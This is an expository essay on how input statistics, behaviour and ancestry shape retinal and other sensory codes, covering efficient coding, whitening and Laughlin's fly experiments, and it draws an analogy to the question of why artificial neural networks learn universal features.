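# How Habitat Shapes Retinal and Sensory Codes, and What This Implies for Neural Network Features

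## What a retina encodes, and why it bears on neural networks

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It converts light into electrical signals, processes them, and sends the result to the brain through the optic nerve. All vertebrate retinas share the same basic plan, but species differ in the wavelengths they detect, the finest detail they can resolve, and the mix of cells that carries the output. Some of these differences correlate with habitat. For example, a fish in a shallow stream and a hawk over open grassland receive very different light. But they also use their eyes for different things and have different evolutionary histories, so a match between eye and habitat does not by itself show what shaped the eye.

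Researchers ask a similar question about artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and language models. Networks trained by different teams often represent similar properties of their input, and researchers disagree about whether the data, the task or the network design is responsible. Studies of animals offer a large body of evidence on this kind of question, if retinas and networks are alike in the relevant ways.

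### From light to the optic nerve

In the retina, photoreceptors absorb light and signal to bipolar cells, which signal to retinal ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Horizontal cells and amacrine cells link these neurons sideways and modify their signals. Hahn, Monavarfeshani and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of neuronal cell classes and types in the vertebrate retina*, compared gene expression in the retinas of 17 species, from lampreys to humans. They found that cells of each class, such as bipolar cells, resemble cells of the same class in other species more than they resemble other classes in their own retina.

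The human retina has about 120 million rods and 6 million cones, the two kinds of photoreceptor, but only about 1.2 million ganglion cells, which carry its output to the brain. With roughly a hundred photoreceptors for every ganglion cell, the eye cannot send the brain a point-by-point copy of the image. *Retinal Ganglion Cells* (Kim, Mahroo and colleagues, 2021) describes the output as parallel signals about contrast, colour, motion, flicker, texture and overall light level, each carried by its own types of ganglion cell.

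One division among these signals, between ON and OFF, begins at the first connection in the retina. Photoreceptors steadily release the chemical messenger glutamate in the dark, and light reduces the release. *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system* (Ichinose and Habib, 2022) explains how bipolar cells turn this one signal into two. Glutamate excites OFF bipolar cells, so they become active when the light dims. ON bipolar cells have a different receptor, through which glutamate suppresses them, so they become active when light reduces the glutamate. OFF bipolar cells feed OFF ganglion cells, which are excited by a decrease in light, and ON bipolar cells feed ON ganglion cells, which are excited by an increase. Some ganglion cells receive input from both kinds of bipolar cell and respond to either change.

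Each ganglion cell responds to only a small part of the scene. Its receptive field is that part and the pattern within it that changes the cell's response. The physiologist Stephen Kuffler recorded from single ganglion cells and found that many receptive fields have a centre and a ring-shaped surround with opposite effects. In an ON cell, light on the centre raises firing and light on the surround lowers it. OFF cells respond in the opposite way.

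To a first approximation, the cell computes the brightness in the centre minus the average brightness in the ring around it. If the centre has brightness 12 and the ring 10, the cell responds to the difference of 2. If both have brightness 100, it hardly responds, even though the light is much stronger. In *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields*, Gupta, Młynarski and colleagues (2023) interpret the surround as a prediction of what the centre will contain. Inhibition subtracts this prediction, and only the remainder goes to the brain.

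Many ganglion cells have more specialised responses than this, for instance to edges or to movement in one direction. Kim and colleagues put the number of types at about 30 in the mouse (some counts reach 40 or more), 23 in the cat, 20 in the rabbit and 18 in primates. These totals depend on whether researchers sort the cells by shape, gene expression or response, and these methods do not always produce the same groups. The number of types is a poor guide to how well an animal sees. Human sight is far sharper than a mouse's, yet two groups, the midget and parasol cells, make up more than 80 percent of human ganglion cells.

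### Colour and acuity

Rods work in dim light and cones in daylight. Cones differ mainly in their opsin, a light-sensitive protein that determines which wavelengths the cell absorbs best. *From water to land* (Baden, 2024) traces vertebrate vision back to five types of photoreceptor in aquatic ancestors: rods, and cones for red, green, blue and ultraviolet. Placental mammals retain only the rods and the descendants of the red and ultraviolet cones. Mice have one cone opsin that absorbs best in the ultraviolet, at 360 nanometres, and another that absorbs best in the green, at 508 nanometres. Most mouse cones contain both. In humans, the ancestral ultraviolet opsin now responds best to blue, and the ancestral red opsin exists in two versions, so people have three kinds of cone.

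A single cone cannot distinguish a dim light at the wavelength it absorbs best from a bright light at another wavelength. Colour vision therefore requires comparing different cone types, which an opponent channel does by subtracting the response of one type from that of another. In some macaque ganglion cells, one cone type excites the cell from the centre of its receptive field, and other types inhibit it from the surround.

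Acuity is the finest detail an eye can resolve. Researchers often measure it in cycles per degree, the number of black and white stripe pairs that fit into one degree of visual angle before they blur together. *The Visual Ecology of Anolis Lizards* puts the human maximum at about 60 and that of a medium-sized anole, a small tree-climbing lizard, at 12 to 14. Most of the gap comes from eye size, since a smaller eye forms a smaller image. Acuity also depends on how densely the photoreceptors are packed and on how many of them share a ganglion cell, because pooling their signals raises sensitivity but loses detail.

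An anole's visual acuity is highest at the fovea, a small region where the photoreceptors are narrowest and most densely packed. At the edge of the retina, acuity falls tenfold, to 1.25 cycles per degree. Acuity varies even more between species. According to *Ecological and morphological correlates of visual acuity in birds*, it varies 30-fold among birds and by at least four orders of magnitude across all animals measured.

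### Input statistics

Input statistics are the regularities in what reaches a sense organ or a network, such as how brightness, contrast and colour vary and correlate.

Neighbouring points in an image tend to have similar brightness because they usually lie on the same object, such as a tree trunk. To measure this similarity, researchers mathematically split the image into gratings of different fineness and record how much power each contributes. If the brightness of neighbouring points were unrelated, fine and coarse gratings would contribute equally. In natural scenes, power instead falls steeply as the gratings get finer, roughly as 1/fⁿ, where f is the fineness in cycles per degree and n is around 2.

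In *Spatiotemporal visual statistics of aquatic environments in the natural habitats of zebrafish*, Cai, Krishna and colleagues (2023) analysed videos from streams and ponds in Assam, India, and from the land beside them. The exponent n averaged 2.40 on land and 2.83 under water. A higher exponent means less fine detail, so neighbouring points are even more alike in a zebrafish's surroundings than on land.

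The other regularity is that the sky is brighter than the ground. Cai and colleagues found that, across both environments, the upper half of the view was on average about 29 percent brighter than the mean for the whole sample, and the lower half about 35 percent darker. Their underwater samples left out Snell's window, the bright disc overhead through which a fish sees the sky, so the difference for a fish is probably larger. *Temporal Statistics of Natural Image Sequences* also reports, from a separate database of natural scenes, that the ground is on average darker than what lies above it.

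Since both regularities hold on land and in water, their presence alone cannot explain why the eyes of fish and land animals differ, but differences in degree might. Besides the steeper exponent, Cai and colleagues found much less variation in contrast under water (a variance of 0.23, against 0.75 on land). Other regularities exist in only one medium. Baden points out that water absorbs and scatters light according to its wavelength, so a distant background can disappear in the ultraviolet, whereas in air distance has little effect on contrast.

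The statistics of the input to a retina depend on both the habitat and the animal. To find out what mice receive, Abballe and Asari (2022) built a camera for *Natural image statistics for mouse vision* with one ultraviolet and one green channel, matching the two mouse opsins, and set it on the ground at the height of a mouse. A bird over the same field would receive different statistics because its receptors and viewpoint are different.

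### Three explanations

Biologists explain differences between retinas in three main ways.

- **Input statistics:** the retina's code fits the regularities of the light that reaches it. The best-developed version is efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons carry as much information about natural input as their limited resources allow.
- **Behaviour:** the code favours whatever the animal needs to see in order to survive and reproduce, even where that is a small or unusual part of the input.
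- **Ancestry and physical limits:** the code reflects the cells and genes that a species inherited, and what an eye of a given size and energy budget can do.

Input statistics, behaviour and ancestry can all shape the same trait, and for many traits all three explanations are plausible. Both flies and humans, for example, have ON and OFF pathways. *Molecular mechanism establishing the OFF pathway in vision* credits the split with encoding natural contrasts efficiently, which fits the explanation from input statistics. It also notes that dedicated OFF pathways detect approaching predators and trigger escape, which fits the explanation from behaviour. Hahn and colleagues found that the genes that distinguish ON from OFF bipolar cells in mice do so broadly across the vertebrates they sampled, as expected if the division came from a common ancestor.

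So a trait that nearly every animal shares is weak evidence for any of the three explanations. Cases where the explanations make different predictions are more useful, such as close relatives in different habitats or distant relatives in the same one.

### The universality claim

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections, or weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients that define such a system. The architecture is its fixed structure of layers and connections. The data are the examples it learns from. The task sets an objective, the quantity that training improves, such as classification accuracy. The learning rule determines how the weights start out and how they change. Training produces features, which are properties of the input that a unit, or a direction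 in the network's activity, represents. A simple feature, such as an edge at a particular angle, appears in many networks and in the visual systems of humans and mice.

Universality is the claim that different networks, and perhaps brains, learn the same features. *Zoom In*, an essay in the online journal Distill, proposes that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes weak universality, in which networks arrive at the same kinds of computation but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge on one shared form.

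Neither version specifies a cause. The narrower, testable claim is that networks learn the same features because they share training data, rather than architecture. If it is right, networks with different architectures should develop similar features when they train on similar data, and networks with the same architecture should develop different features when their data differ enough. In animals, ancestry corresponds to architecture and habitat to data, so the two informative comparisons are between distantly related species in similar habitats and between closely related species in different habitats.

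Evidence from neural networks is still inconclusive. Simon and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that shared representations may come from structure in the data. They add that nobody fully knows how widely networks converge, and that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models on the same 22,248 images of objects. They reduced each model's pattern of similarities among the images to 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. Differences in architecture, objective or training data did not explain which dimensions recurred. Untrained networks scored near the bottom, so some kind of training is necessary. The training data result is a problem for the narrower claim, though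 perhaps a smaller one than it seems, because the training sets may well share the relevant statistics. They included ImageNet and LAION, large collections made up mostly of photographs from the web.

The table sets out the comparison that would let evidence about animals bear on the narrower claim.

| In animals | In a neural network | Explanation that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the habitat | Training data | Input statistics |
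| Behavioural demands | Objective | Behaviour |
| Ancestry and body | Architecture and initialisation | Ancestry and physical limits |
| Natural selection | Training procedure | All three, as the process that does the fitting |

Initialisation means the values of the weights before training. Simon and colleagues count it as part of the learning rule, but here it fits more naturally with architecture, because both are set before any data arrive, much like an animal's inheritance.

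Other researchers have drawn similar parallels. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) compares the constraints that architecture, training data and objectives place on a network to the ecological constraints on an animal, and Simon and colleagues call convergent evolution an apt analogy for universality. Whether the comparison holds is still an open question. The third row already looks strained, because natural selection can rebuild a retina's wiring over many generations, while ordinary training changes a network's weights but not its architecture.

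## The view that input statistics determine the code

The psychologist Fred Attneave in 1954 and the physiologist Horace Barlow in 1961 proposed that the early stages of sensory processing remove whatever is predictable from their input. They took the idea from information theory, which grew out of 1940s communications engineering. According to *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, Barlow proposed that ganglion cells fire few impulses for expected inputs and more for unexpected ones. Impulses use energy, and fibres that fire faster have to be thicker. A retina that passed on the predictable parts of a scene at full strength would therefore waste energy and space in the optic nerve.

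Which inputs are predictable depends on where the animal lives. Field (1987) compared several ways of coding six natural images and argued that a code's efficiency is meaningful only relative to the images it is likely to encode. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) interprets Barlow the same way, treating efficient coding as a claim about the distribution of natural stimuli.

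In its strongest form, the hypothesis lets a theorist calculate the code from the statistics of the input, the limits on the neurons, and the rule that the neurons should carry as much information as those limits allow. The calculation does not use the animal's diet, predators or ancestry. If two habitats differ by a known amount, the theorist can predict how much the two codes should differ and test that prediction against measurements.

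### Two kinds of redundancy

*Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) sets out the mathematics. A message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare message is more informative than a common one. The average over all messages is the entropy, H. The capacity, C, is the most that the same set of symbols could carry, which happens when the symbols are equally common and independent of one another. Redundancy is the unused fraction of the capacity, 1 − H/C.

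A neuron with four distinguishable response levels has a capacity of 2 bits per response, which it reaches when it uses all four equally often. If it uses one level half the time, another a quarter of the time and the other two an eighth of the time each, the average falls to 1.75 bits, a redundancy of 12.5 percent.

Redundancy also comes from correlations between symbols, which usually contribute more. Atick reports that in written English, unequal letter frequencies produce a redundancy of about 15 percent, and correlations, such as the H that often follows a T, add about 55 percent. Natural images are even more redundant. Television engineers in the 1950s found that their redundancy could be well above 90 percent.

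Atick also quotes old estimates of how much data the visual system must discard. The photoreceptors gather more than 5 million bits per second, while human perception seems to handle 40 to 50. Both figures may be rough, but they differ by a factor of about 100,000. Removing redundancy is one way to narrow this gap without losing information the animal could have used.

### One neuron with a limited range

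The simplest prediction concerns how evenly a single cell uses its response levels. In a fly's eye, neurons called large monopolar cells sit behind the photoreceptors and respond to contrast, which is the difference between the light at a point and the local average, divided by that average. A contrast of 0 means no difference, and −1 means complete darkness. The cell's voltage can rise or fall only within a limited range. If the cell is too sensitive, many contrasts push it to its limit and it cannot distinguish them. If it is not sensitive enough, nearly all its responses fall in the middle of the range.

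When noise is small enough to ignore, the best response curve uses every level equally often. Let P(c) be the probability density of contrast c, and let o be the response, which runs from 0 to a maximum of o_max. A narrow band of contrasts occurs exactly as often as the band of responses it produces, so

P(o) do = P(c) dc.

Equal use of all levels means that P(o) = 1/o_max. Substituting this and integrating up from the lowest contrast gives

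o(c) = o_max × (the fraction of inputs with contrast below c).

The fraction on the right is the cumulative distribution of the input. If 30 percent of the contrasts in the habitat are lower than a given contrast, that contrast should produce 30 percent of the maximum response. The slope of the curve at any contrast is proportional to how common that contrast is, so the cell is most sensitive to changes around the most common contrasts.

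Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, tested this on the blowfly. He measured contrasts outdoors by scanning horizontally across dry woodland and lakeside vegetation. van Hateren (1997), in *Processing of natural time series of intensities by the visual system of the blowfly*, adds that the light detector's aperture was similar to a fly photoreceptor's, and that contrast averaged 0.4 over scans of 25 to 50 degrees. In the lab, Laughlin let the fly's cells adapt to a steady background, suddenly brightened or dimmed the light, and recorded the response. The average responses lay close to the cumulative curve of contrasts from the outdoor scans.

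Laughlin derived the shape of the predicted curve from outdoor measurements, independently of the recordings, so the match is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But any distribution with a single hump has an S-shaped cumulative curve, and many neurons have S-shaped response curves, so the match in steepness is better evidence than the match in shape. Laughlin also compared only one species with one distribution of contrasts, so the experiment could not show whether the curve changes with habitat.

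The theory predicts such a change. Suppose contrasts are spread evenly from −0.5 to +0.5 in one habitat and from −0.2 to +0.2 in another. The ideal response curve climbs from zero to its maximum over each habitat's range of contrasts, so it is 2.5 times steeper in the second habitat. A change in contrast of 0.1 should move the response by 10 percent of its maximum in the first habitat and by 25 percent in the second.

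A cell whose curve suits the first habitat would use only 40 percent of its range in the second and lose log₂(2.5), or about 1.3 bits, from every response. A cell suited to the second habitat would do badly in the first, where 60 percent of contrasts would drive it to one limit or the other.

Real habitats differ by roughly this much. Cai and colleagues measured a lower variance in contrast under water than on land. If the two distributions had the same shape, the ideal curve would be about 1.8 times steeper under water, because the width of a distribution grows with the square root of its variance.

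A difference in steepness between two species would still be hard to interpret, because individual cells change their curves as the light changes. Van Hateren had a person walk around outdoors with a light detector on a headband, then replayed the recorded light to blowfly cells. During a 45-minute walk through meadows and woods on a sunny day, most intensities fell within a 300- to 1,000-fold range. The distribution of intensities varied considerably from one minute to the next, but the distribution of the monopolar cells' responses hardly changed. Part of this adjustment took only a few tens of milliseconds.

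Zheng, Nikolaev and colleagues (2009), in *Network Adaptation Improves Temporal Representation of Naturalistic Stimuli in Drosophila Eye*, repeatedly showed fruit flies a one-second pattern of natural contrasts. The flies' monopolar cells spread their responses over a wider range, with a time constant of about 1.4 seconds in bright light and 5.4 seconds in dim light. The responses never reached an even distribution, which would be ideal if their extremes were limited, or the bell-shaped distribution that would be ideal if their variance were limited.

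A fly that moves from woodland to open water may have a suitable response curve within seconds, with no genetic change. This rapid adaptation supports the idea that input statistics determine the code, but on a much shorter timescale than the one over which species diverge. To find an inherited difference between two species, a researcher would have to expose both to the same light beforehand and then compare their response curves.

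Laughlin's rule also treats each cell in isolation. Neighbouring cells receive similar light, so if they all had the same curve, their outputs would be largely redundant. *A heterogeneous population code at the first synapse of vision* reports that cones vary locally in how they convert light into output, which reduces this redundancy somewhat. Most of the theory, however, deals with correlations between neighbours by filtering.

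### Whitening

The response of many ganglion cells is roughly a weighted sum of the signals from nearby photoreceptors. Atick describes such a cell by its filter K(f), the factor by which it amplifies a grating of fineness f. If the input has power R(f) at that fineness, the output has power K(f)²R(f).

The aim is to remove correlations between the outputs without throwing information away. For filters of this kind, Atick shows that the best K(f) minimises

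E = ∫ K²R df − ρ ∫ log(K²) df.

The first term is the total output power. Alone, it would favour a filter that blocked everything. The second term prevents this by penalising lost information, and the constant ρ sets the size of the penalty. At each value of f, the minimum lies where the derivative with respect to K² is zero:

R − ρ/K² = 0, so K(f) is proportional to R(f)^(−1/2).

With this filter, K²R is the same at every f. This is called whitening, and it requires the filter to amplify a frequency more when the input has less power there. Since the power of natural scenes falls roughly as 1/f², the ideal K(f) rises in proportion to f. For example, a grating of 4 cycles per degree has a sixteenth of the power of one at 1 cycle per degree. Amplifying it fourfold multiplies its power by sixteen, which makes the two equal.

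A receptive field with a centre and an opposing surround does something close to this. The bars of a very coarse grating are so wide that centre and surround receive nearly the same light, and their effects cancel. In a finer grating, a bright bar can cover the centre while dark bars cover much of the surround, so the cell responds strongly.

Atick checked the prediction against published curves of how well observers detect gratings in bright light. If the eye whitens its input, multiplying each curve by 1/f, the amplitude of natural scenes at spatial frequency f, should give a flat line. The line was flat up to the spatial frequency where sensitivity peaked, and fell for finer gratings. These curves measure the whole visual system, though. Later recordings from individual ganglion cells found less whitening than the theory predicts. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between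 Artificial and Natural Stimuli* reports this for three of four cell types.

Whitening also leaves some structure in place. A linear filter can remove only correlations between pairs of points, and images contain more complex regularities, such as long continuous edges. Atick suggests that the visual cortex deals with some of these at later stages.

### Noise and dim light

The filter in the previous section would amplify the finest gratings most, and noise is most troublesome in those gratings. Suppose the signal power at fineness f is 1/f² and the noise power is 0.01 at every fineness. The table shows what full whitening would do.

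| Fineness (cycles per degree) | Signal power before filtering | Noise power before filtering | Signal power after | Noise power after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 1 | 4 |

At 20 cycles per degree, four fifths of the output power would be noise. A better filter's gain rises with f while the signal is well above the noise, and falls once the noise dominates. This is a band-pass filter, which favours a middle band of frequencies and weakens those on either side.

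van Hateren (1992), in *A theory of maximizing sensory information*, derives the whole curve from one rule: carry as much information as possible through a noisy channel with a limited response range. The information at each fineness grows as the logarithm of 1 plus the signal-to-noise ratio, which rewards spreading resources widely. Two gratings with ratios of 50 each give log₂(51) + log₂(51), or 11.3, on this measure. One with a ratio of 100 and another with a ratio of 0 give only 6.7. It therefore pays to reduce the strong coarse gratings and spend the range on weaker ones, until these become too noisy to be worth sending. Under van Hateren's assumptions, the best filter peaks where signal and noise have equal power, which is 10 cycles per degree in the example.

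Dim light moves that peak to a lower spatial frequency. Photons arrive at random, so noise power falls in proportion to the light level, while signal power falls with its square. Making the scene 100 times dimmer therefore lowers the signal-to-noise ratio 100-fold. In the example, signal and noise become equal at 1 cycle per degree instead of 10. Nearly everything the eye could resolve then lies beyond the peak, so the filter is low-pass: it passes coarse gratings and suppresses fine ones. In the retina, this corresponds to a weaker surround and the pooling of signals over a larger area. It makes the outputs of neighbouring cells *more* redundant, which is useful when any single signal is unreliable.

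Atick compared a version of this prediction with measurements of human sensitivity at many light levels. After choosing a few constants, including the blur of the eye's optics and the strength of the noise, Atick varied only the light level from curve to curve. The predicted curves fit the data reasonably well and showed the same shift from band-pass to low-pass.

### A habitat with less fine detail

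If power in another habitat falls as 1/f³, fine detail is scarcer there. Van Hateren's approximations give the slope of the best filter for both habitats if we ignore the eye's optics.

| Power spectrum | Bright light (signal far above noise) | Dim light (noise above signal) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/f² | Rises as f; doubling f multiplies the gain by 2 | Falls as f^(−1/2); doubling f multiplies the gain by 0.71 |
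| 1/f³ | Rises as f^(3/2); doubling f multiplies the gain by 2.8 | Falls as f^(−3/4); doubling f multiplies the gain by 0.59 |

In bright light, the animal in the second habitat needs a filter that rises more steeply, with surrounds that cancel coarse patterns more thoroughly. But the filter should also start to fall at a lower spatial frequency. If both habitats have the same power at 1 cycle per degree and the same noise as before, the signal falls to the noise level at 10 cycles per degree in the first habitat and at about 4.6 in the second. The ideal retina for the second habitat therefore emphasizes fine detail less, because less of it is above the noise.

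A tenfold drop in light should also shift the peak less in the second habitat (by a factor of about 2.2) than in the first (about 3.2).

The difference between real habitats is smaller. With the exponents Cai and colleagues measured, each doubling of f should multiply the gain by 2.3 on land and by 2.7 under water, a difference of about 16 percent. Ganglion cells vary, and light level alone can change the slope of the filter from rising to falling, so a test of this prediction would have to match the light level and noise closely and use enough cells of the same type in each species to detect the difference.

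Atick uses the same reasoning to explain why goldfish and primates code colour differently, and Gupta and colleagues use it to explain how receptive fields change across a single mouse retina.

### Tests in flies

One of the most demanding tests of the theory used the blowfly. In *Real and optimal neural images in early vision* (1992), van Hateren scanned an image across the eye while recording from a second-order neuron, to build up a picture of the scene as that stage of the visual system represents it. Van Hateren compared this picture with one calculated by maximising information, given the statistics of natural images.

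The predictions and measurements corresponded well over 5.5 log units of light intensity, a range of about 300,000-fold. In bright conditions, the fly's cells subtracted signals from neighbouring points and from the recent past, which reduced redundancy. In dim conditions, they averaged over space and time. The change from subtracting to averaging makes the match persuasive, because a theory that predicted only the removal of redundancy would have failed in dim light.

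Fruit flies show the same tendency. Zheng and colleagues found that in dim light the connection between photoreceptors and monopolar cells passed mainly slow changes, and that it shifted towards faster ones in bright light. van Hateren's recordings of blowflies watching natural light also fit the view that input statistics determine the code. The power of the incoming light was roughly inversely proportional to flicker frequency, while the power of the monopolar cells' responses was nearly flat over a substantial range of frequencies.

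In the same 1997 paper, however, van Hateren concluded that the fly's neurons are more sophisticated than the theory. The calculated filters are fixed for a given background light, whereas the real cells adjust to local conditions within the scene. The theory also assumes that light intensities follow a bell-shaped distribution, but natural scenes have many low intensities and a few very high ones, which the real cells handle better than the calculated filters.

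### Tests in primates

Doi, Gauthier and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Coding of Spatial Information in the Primate Retina*, tested this view at the level of individual connections. They used a dense array of electrodes to record from patches of retina from three macaques, well away from the fovea. They showed a flickering pattern with very small pixels to estimate how strongly each cone drove each ganglion cell. The largest patch had 706 cones and 131 ganglion cells, which were ON and OFF midget and parasol cells.

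They then calculated the best possible connections for the same cones, with 62 natural images as input, blurred as the eye would blur them. The ideal retina had to have the same number of ganglion cells as the real one, the same total variance in their responses and the same total squared connection strength.

The measured connections preserved 59.4 percent of the information in the cones, and the ideal ones preserved 74.8 percent. The real retinas therefore preserved about 80 percent as much information as the optimum (82.4, 81.2 and 74.2 percent in the three animals).

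Redundancy matched the prediction even more closely. On average, 86.5 percent of the information from one cone was also available from others. Among ganglion cells of the same type, the average was 28.7 percent, compared with 26.3 percent in the ideal retina. This result shows that an efficient retina should keep some redundancy, because repetition protects against noise. Earlier researchers had taken the redundancy among ganglion cells as evidence against efficient coding.

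The shapes of the receptive fields are a poor test of the theory, because many sets of connections carry exactly the same information using the same resources, and some of them look nothing like a retina. Doi and colleagues searched these sets for the one closest to the real connections and found that it still differed from them by a squared error of 41.5 percent, compared with 194 percent for sets picked at random. The real receptive fields are therefore near one of many optima, but the theory does not explain why the retina has that one rather than another.

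The theory does determine how the outgoing connections of different cones should overlap. Neighbouring cones should connect to ganglion cells in similar ways, cones somewhat further apart in opposing ways, and distant cones in unrelated ways. The recordings showed this pattern on average, though with much more scatter than in the ideal retina.

Doi and colleagues also simulated a developing retina that followed simple local rules. Each ganglion cell adjusted its connections until its responses varied by a set amount, each cone kept the total strength of its connections fixed, and long connections were forbidden. The simulation reached 82.4 percent efficiency, and Doi and colleagues consider this a plausible way for a real retina to become efficient. The result also suggests that a fairly generic wiring plan can produce most of the possible efficiency, in which case the real retina's 80 percent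 would be weak evidence of a close fit to one habitat. A stronger test would calculate the same retina's efficiency on scenes from several habitats and check whether it is highest for its own habitat.

The model leaves out time, which may partly explain why its ideal retina doesn't need separate midget and parasol cells. *Efficient coding by midget and parasol ganglion cells* (2020) used natural movies and human retinas, and found that the two types cover adjacent ranges of spatial detail and speed, each with the same amount of stimulus power. If this is a general rule, the boundary between the ranges should move with habitat. Where scenes have less fine detail, the point that splits the power in half is at a coarser scale, so the boundary should be too.

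### Hearing and smell

Researchers have also applied the argument to other senses, since nothing in it is specific to light. For hearing, Lewicki (2002) and Smith and Lewicki (2006) derived auditory filters from recordings of natural sounds and speech. As with whitening, they started with the statistics of the sounds, found the filters that represent the sounds most efficiently, and compared those with the filters in real ears.

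A filter that locates a sound precisely in time cannot also identify its pitch precisely. Filters that respond quickly over a wide range of pitches suit brief cracks and rustles, while slower filters tuned to a narrow range suit long, steady calls. An animal whose surroundings contain mostly one kind of sound should therefore have filters suited to that kind. The best test of this prediction would compare close relatives that have similar ears but live among different sounds.

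In smell, receptor cells are the scarce resource. Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex*, note that most animals use a few hundred to a thousand types of smell receptor to encode mixtures of tens of thousands of possible airborne molecules. Tesileanu and other colleagues (2019) asked how many copies of each receptor type an efficient nose should have. Extra copies average out noise, which helps most for receptors whose responses vary a lot in the animal's surroundings and less for receptors that duplicate information from others.

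The proportions of receptor types should therefore depend on the odours an animal meets, so they can differ even between animals with the same receptor genes. Even when each odour is equally common in two habitats, the best proportions would differ if some odours rarely occur together in one habitat but always do in the other.

For hearing and smell, the 2022 review says only that these analyses suggest a fit between the sense organ and the environment. This is weaker support than vision has. Like Laughlin's experiment, a fit to one collection of sounds or odours leaves open whether a different environment would produce a different code.

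### What the calculation takes as given

The predictions in this section depend on more than the input. Doi and colleagues point out that their ideal retina would whiten its input only if the cones were free of noise and response variance were the only quantity penalised. If the cones are noisy, or if maintaining connections is also penalised, the best filter is different even though the scenes are the same. The claim that input statistics determine the code is therefore conditional on a goal of maximising information and a given set of noise levels and penalties. Similarly, a claim that training data determine a neural network's features would be conditional on a fixed objective and architecture.

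The theory's prediction can reverse depending on where noise enters. When most of the noise enters after the filter, the best strategy is to turn down the strongest signals, as in whitening. When most of it enters before the filter, it is better to favour the signals that vary most, because amplifying a weak signal amplifies its noise equally. Tesileanu and colleagues describe experiments in which people had to spot a strip of patterned texture against a random background, or a random strip against a patterned one. People were most sensitive to the kinds of pattern that vary most across natural images, which is what the theory predicts when input noise dominates and the opposite of what whitening would predict.

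This flexibility is useful but also risky, because a theorist who chooses the noise after seeing the data can use efficient coding to explain either an eye that suppresses common patterns or one that emphasises them. The fly experiments are convincing partly because light level changes the noise in a known way. Doi and colleagues had to assume signal-to-noise ratios of 1 in the cones and 10 in the ganglion cells because measurements do not establish these values, but changing either ratio tenfold made little difference to their results.

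Finally, the calculation treats every bit as equally valuable. Tesileanu and colleagues define efficient coding as maximising the information that is *relevant for behaviour*, but they note that researchers studying the early stages of a sense usually assume that the neurons have already selected something useful. Atick makes an exception for animals with very specific needs, which could evolve "bug detectors" early in the visual pathway. These cells respond to one important kind of object and discard almost everything else.

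## The view that behaviour determines the code

Atick treats the "bug detectors" described in research on frogs as an exception. On the behavioural view, they are closer to typical, and two animals with identical input could need different codes because they must act on different things.

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, called this view the "password" hypothesis. It holds that certain stimuli trigger certain responses, as a small moving object makes a frog snap, and that neurons early in the pathway distinguish those stimuli from all others. Barlow also made his proposal about redundancy in the same chapter, and thought both could be true.

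One objection is that a response also depends on the animal's state, which the sense organ has no information about. Barlow agreed that a cell near the skin could not determine whether an animal should scratch. But the cell could still separate the stimuli worth scratching from the rest, and later stages could determine the response.

Efficiency also supports the behavioural view. *Eyes Matched to the Prize*, a review of insect vision, points out that small brains cannot encode every feature of their surroundings, because computation takes too much time and energy. Matched filters, the biologist Rüdiger Wehner's term for neurons tuned to a few essential features, save most of that time and energy.

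### What the frog's retina detects

Frogs use vision for only a few things. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog leaps at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, but will starve among food that does not move. It escapes enemies by jumping towards darker places.

Barlow recorded from frog ganglion cells in 1953. Some responded briefly when a light came on and again when it went off, and they were very sensitive to movement. Since small moving objects make frogs hunt, he suggested that these ON-OFF cells detect prey.

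Lettvin and colleagues used more natural stimuli than spots of light. They placed a frog's eye at the centre of a metal hemisphere, moved objects across the inner surface with magnets, and recorded from fibres of the optic nerve. Most fibres fell into one of four groups.

| Group | What the fibres respond to | Approximate width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | A sharp edge, moving or still | 2° |
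| Convexity detectors | A small dark object that moves into the field, even after it stops | 7° in one example |
| Moving-edge detectors | Any edge, but only while it moves | 12° |
| Dimming detectors | A fall in light | 15° |

The convexity detectors were the most specialised. They did not respond to the straight edge of a large dark square, but they did when a corner entered their receptive field first. They also did not respond when Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's viewpoint, in front of the eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was stuck to the photograph and both moved together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call them "bug perceivers."

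The responses also changed little when the light became 300 times dimmer, which suits an animal that has to find food and avoid predators in any light.

These experiments show that some of the frog's ganglion cells are highly selective, but not why. Efficient coding could also explain the photograph test. When the whole scene moves, the motion at one point predicts the motion everywhere else, so cells that remove predictable signals should respond weakly. They should respond more strongly to a fly moving on its own, because the rest of the scene does not predict its motion. Lettvin and colleagues did not measure the statistics of the frog's surroundings, so they could not compare the two explanations.

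Researchers can also easily match a cell to a behaviour after seeing its responses. Barlow suggested that the ON-OFF cells, which are the moving-edge detectors in the table, might detect prey, but Lettvin and colleagues assigned prey detection to a different group of cells.

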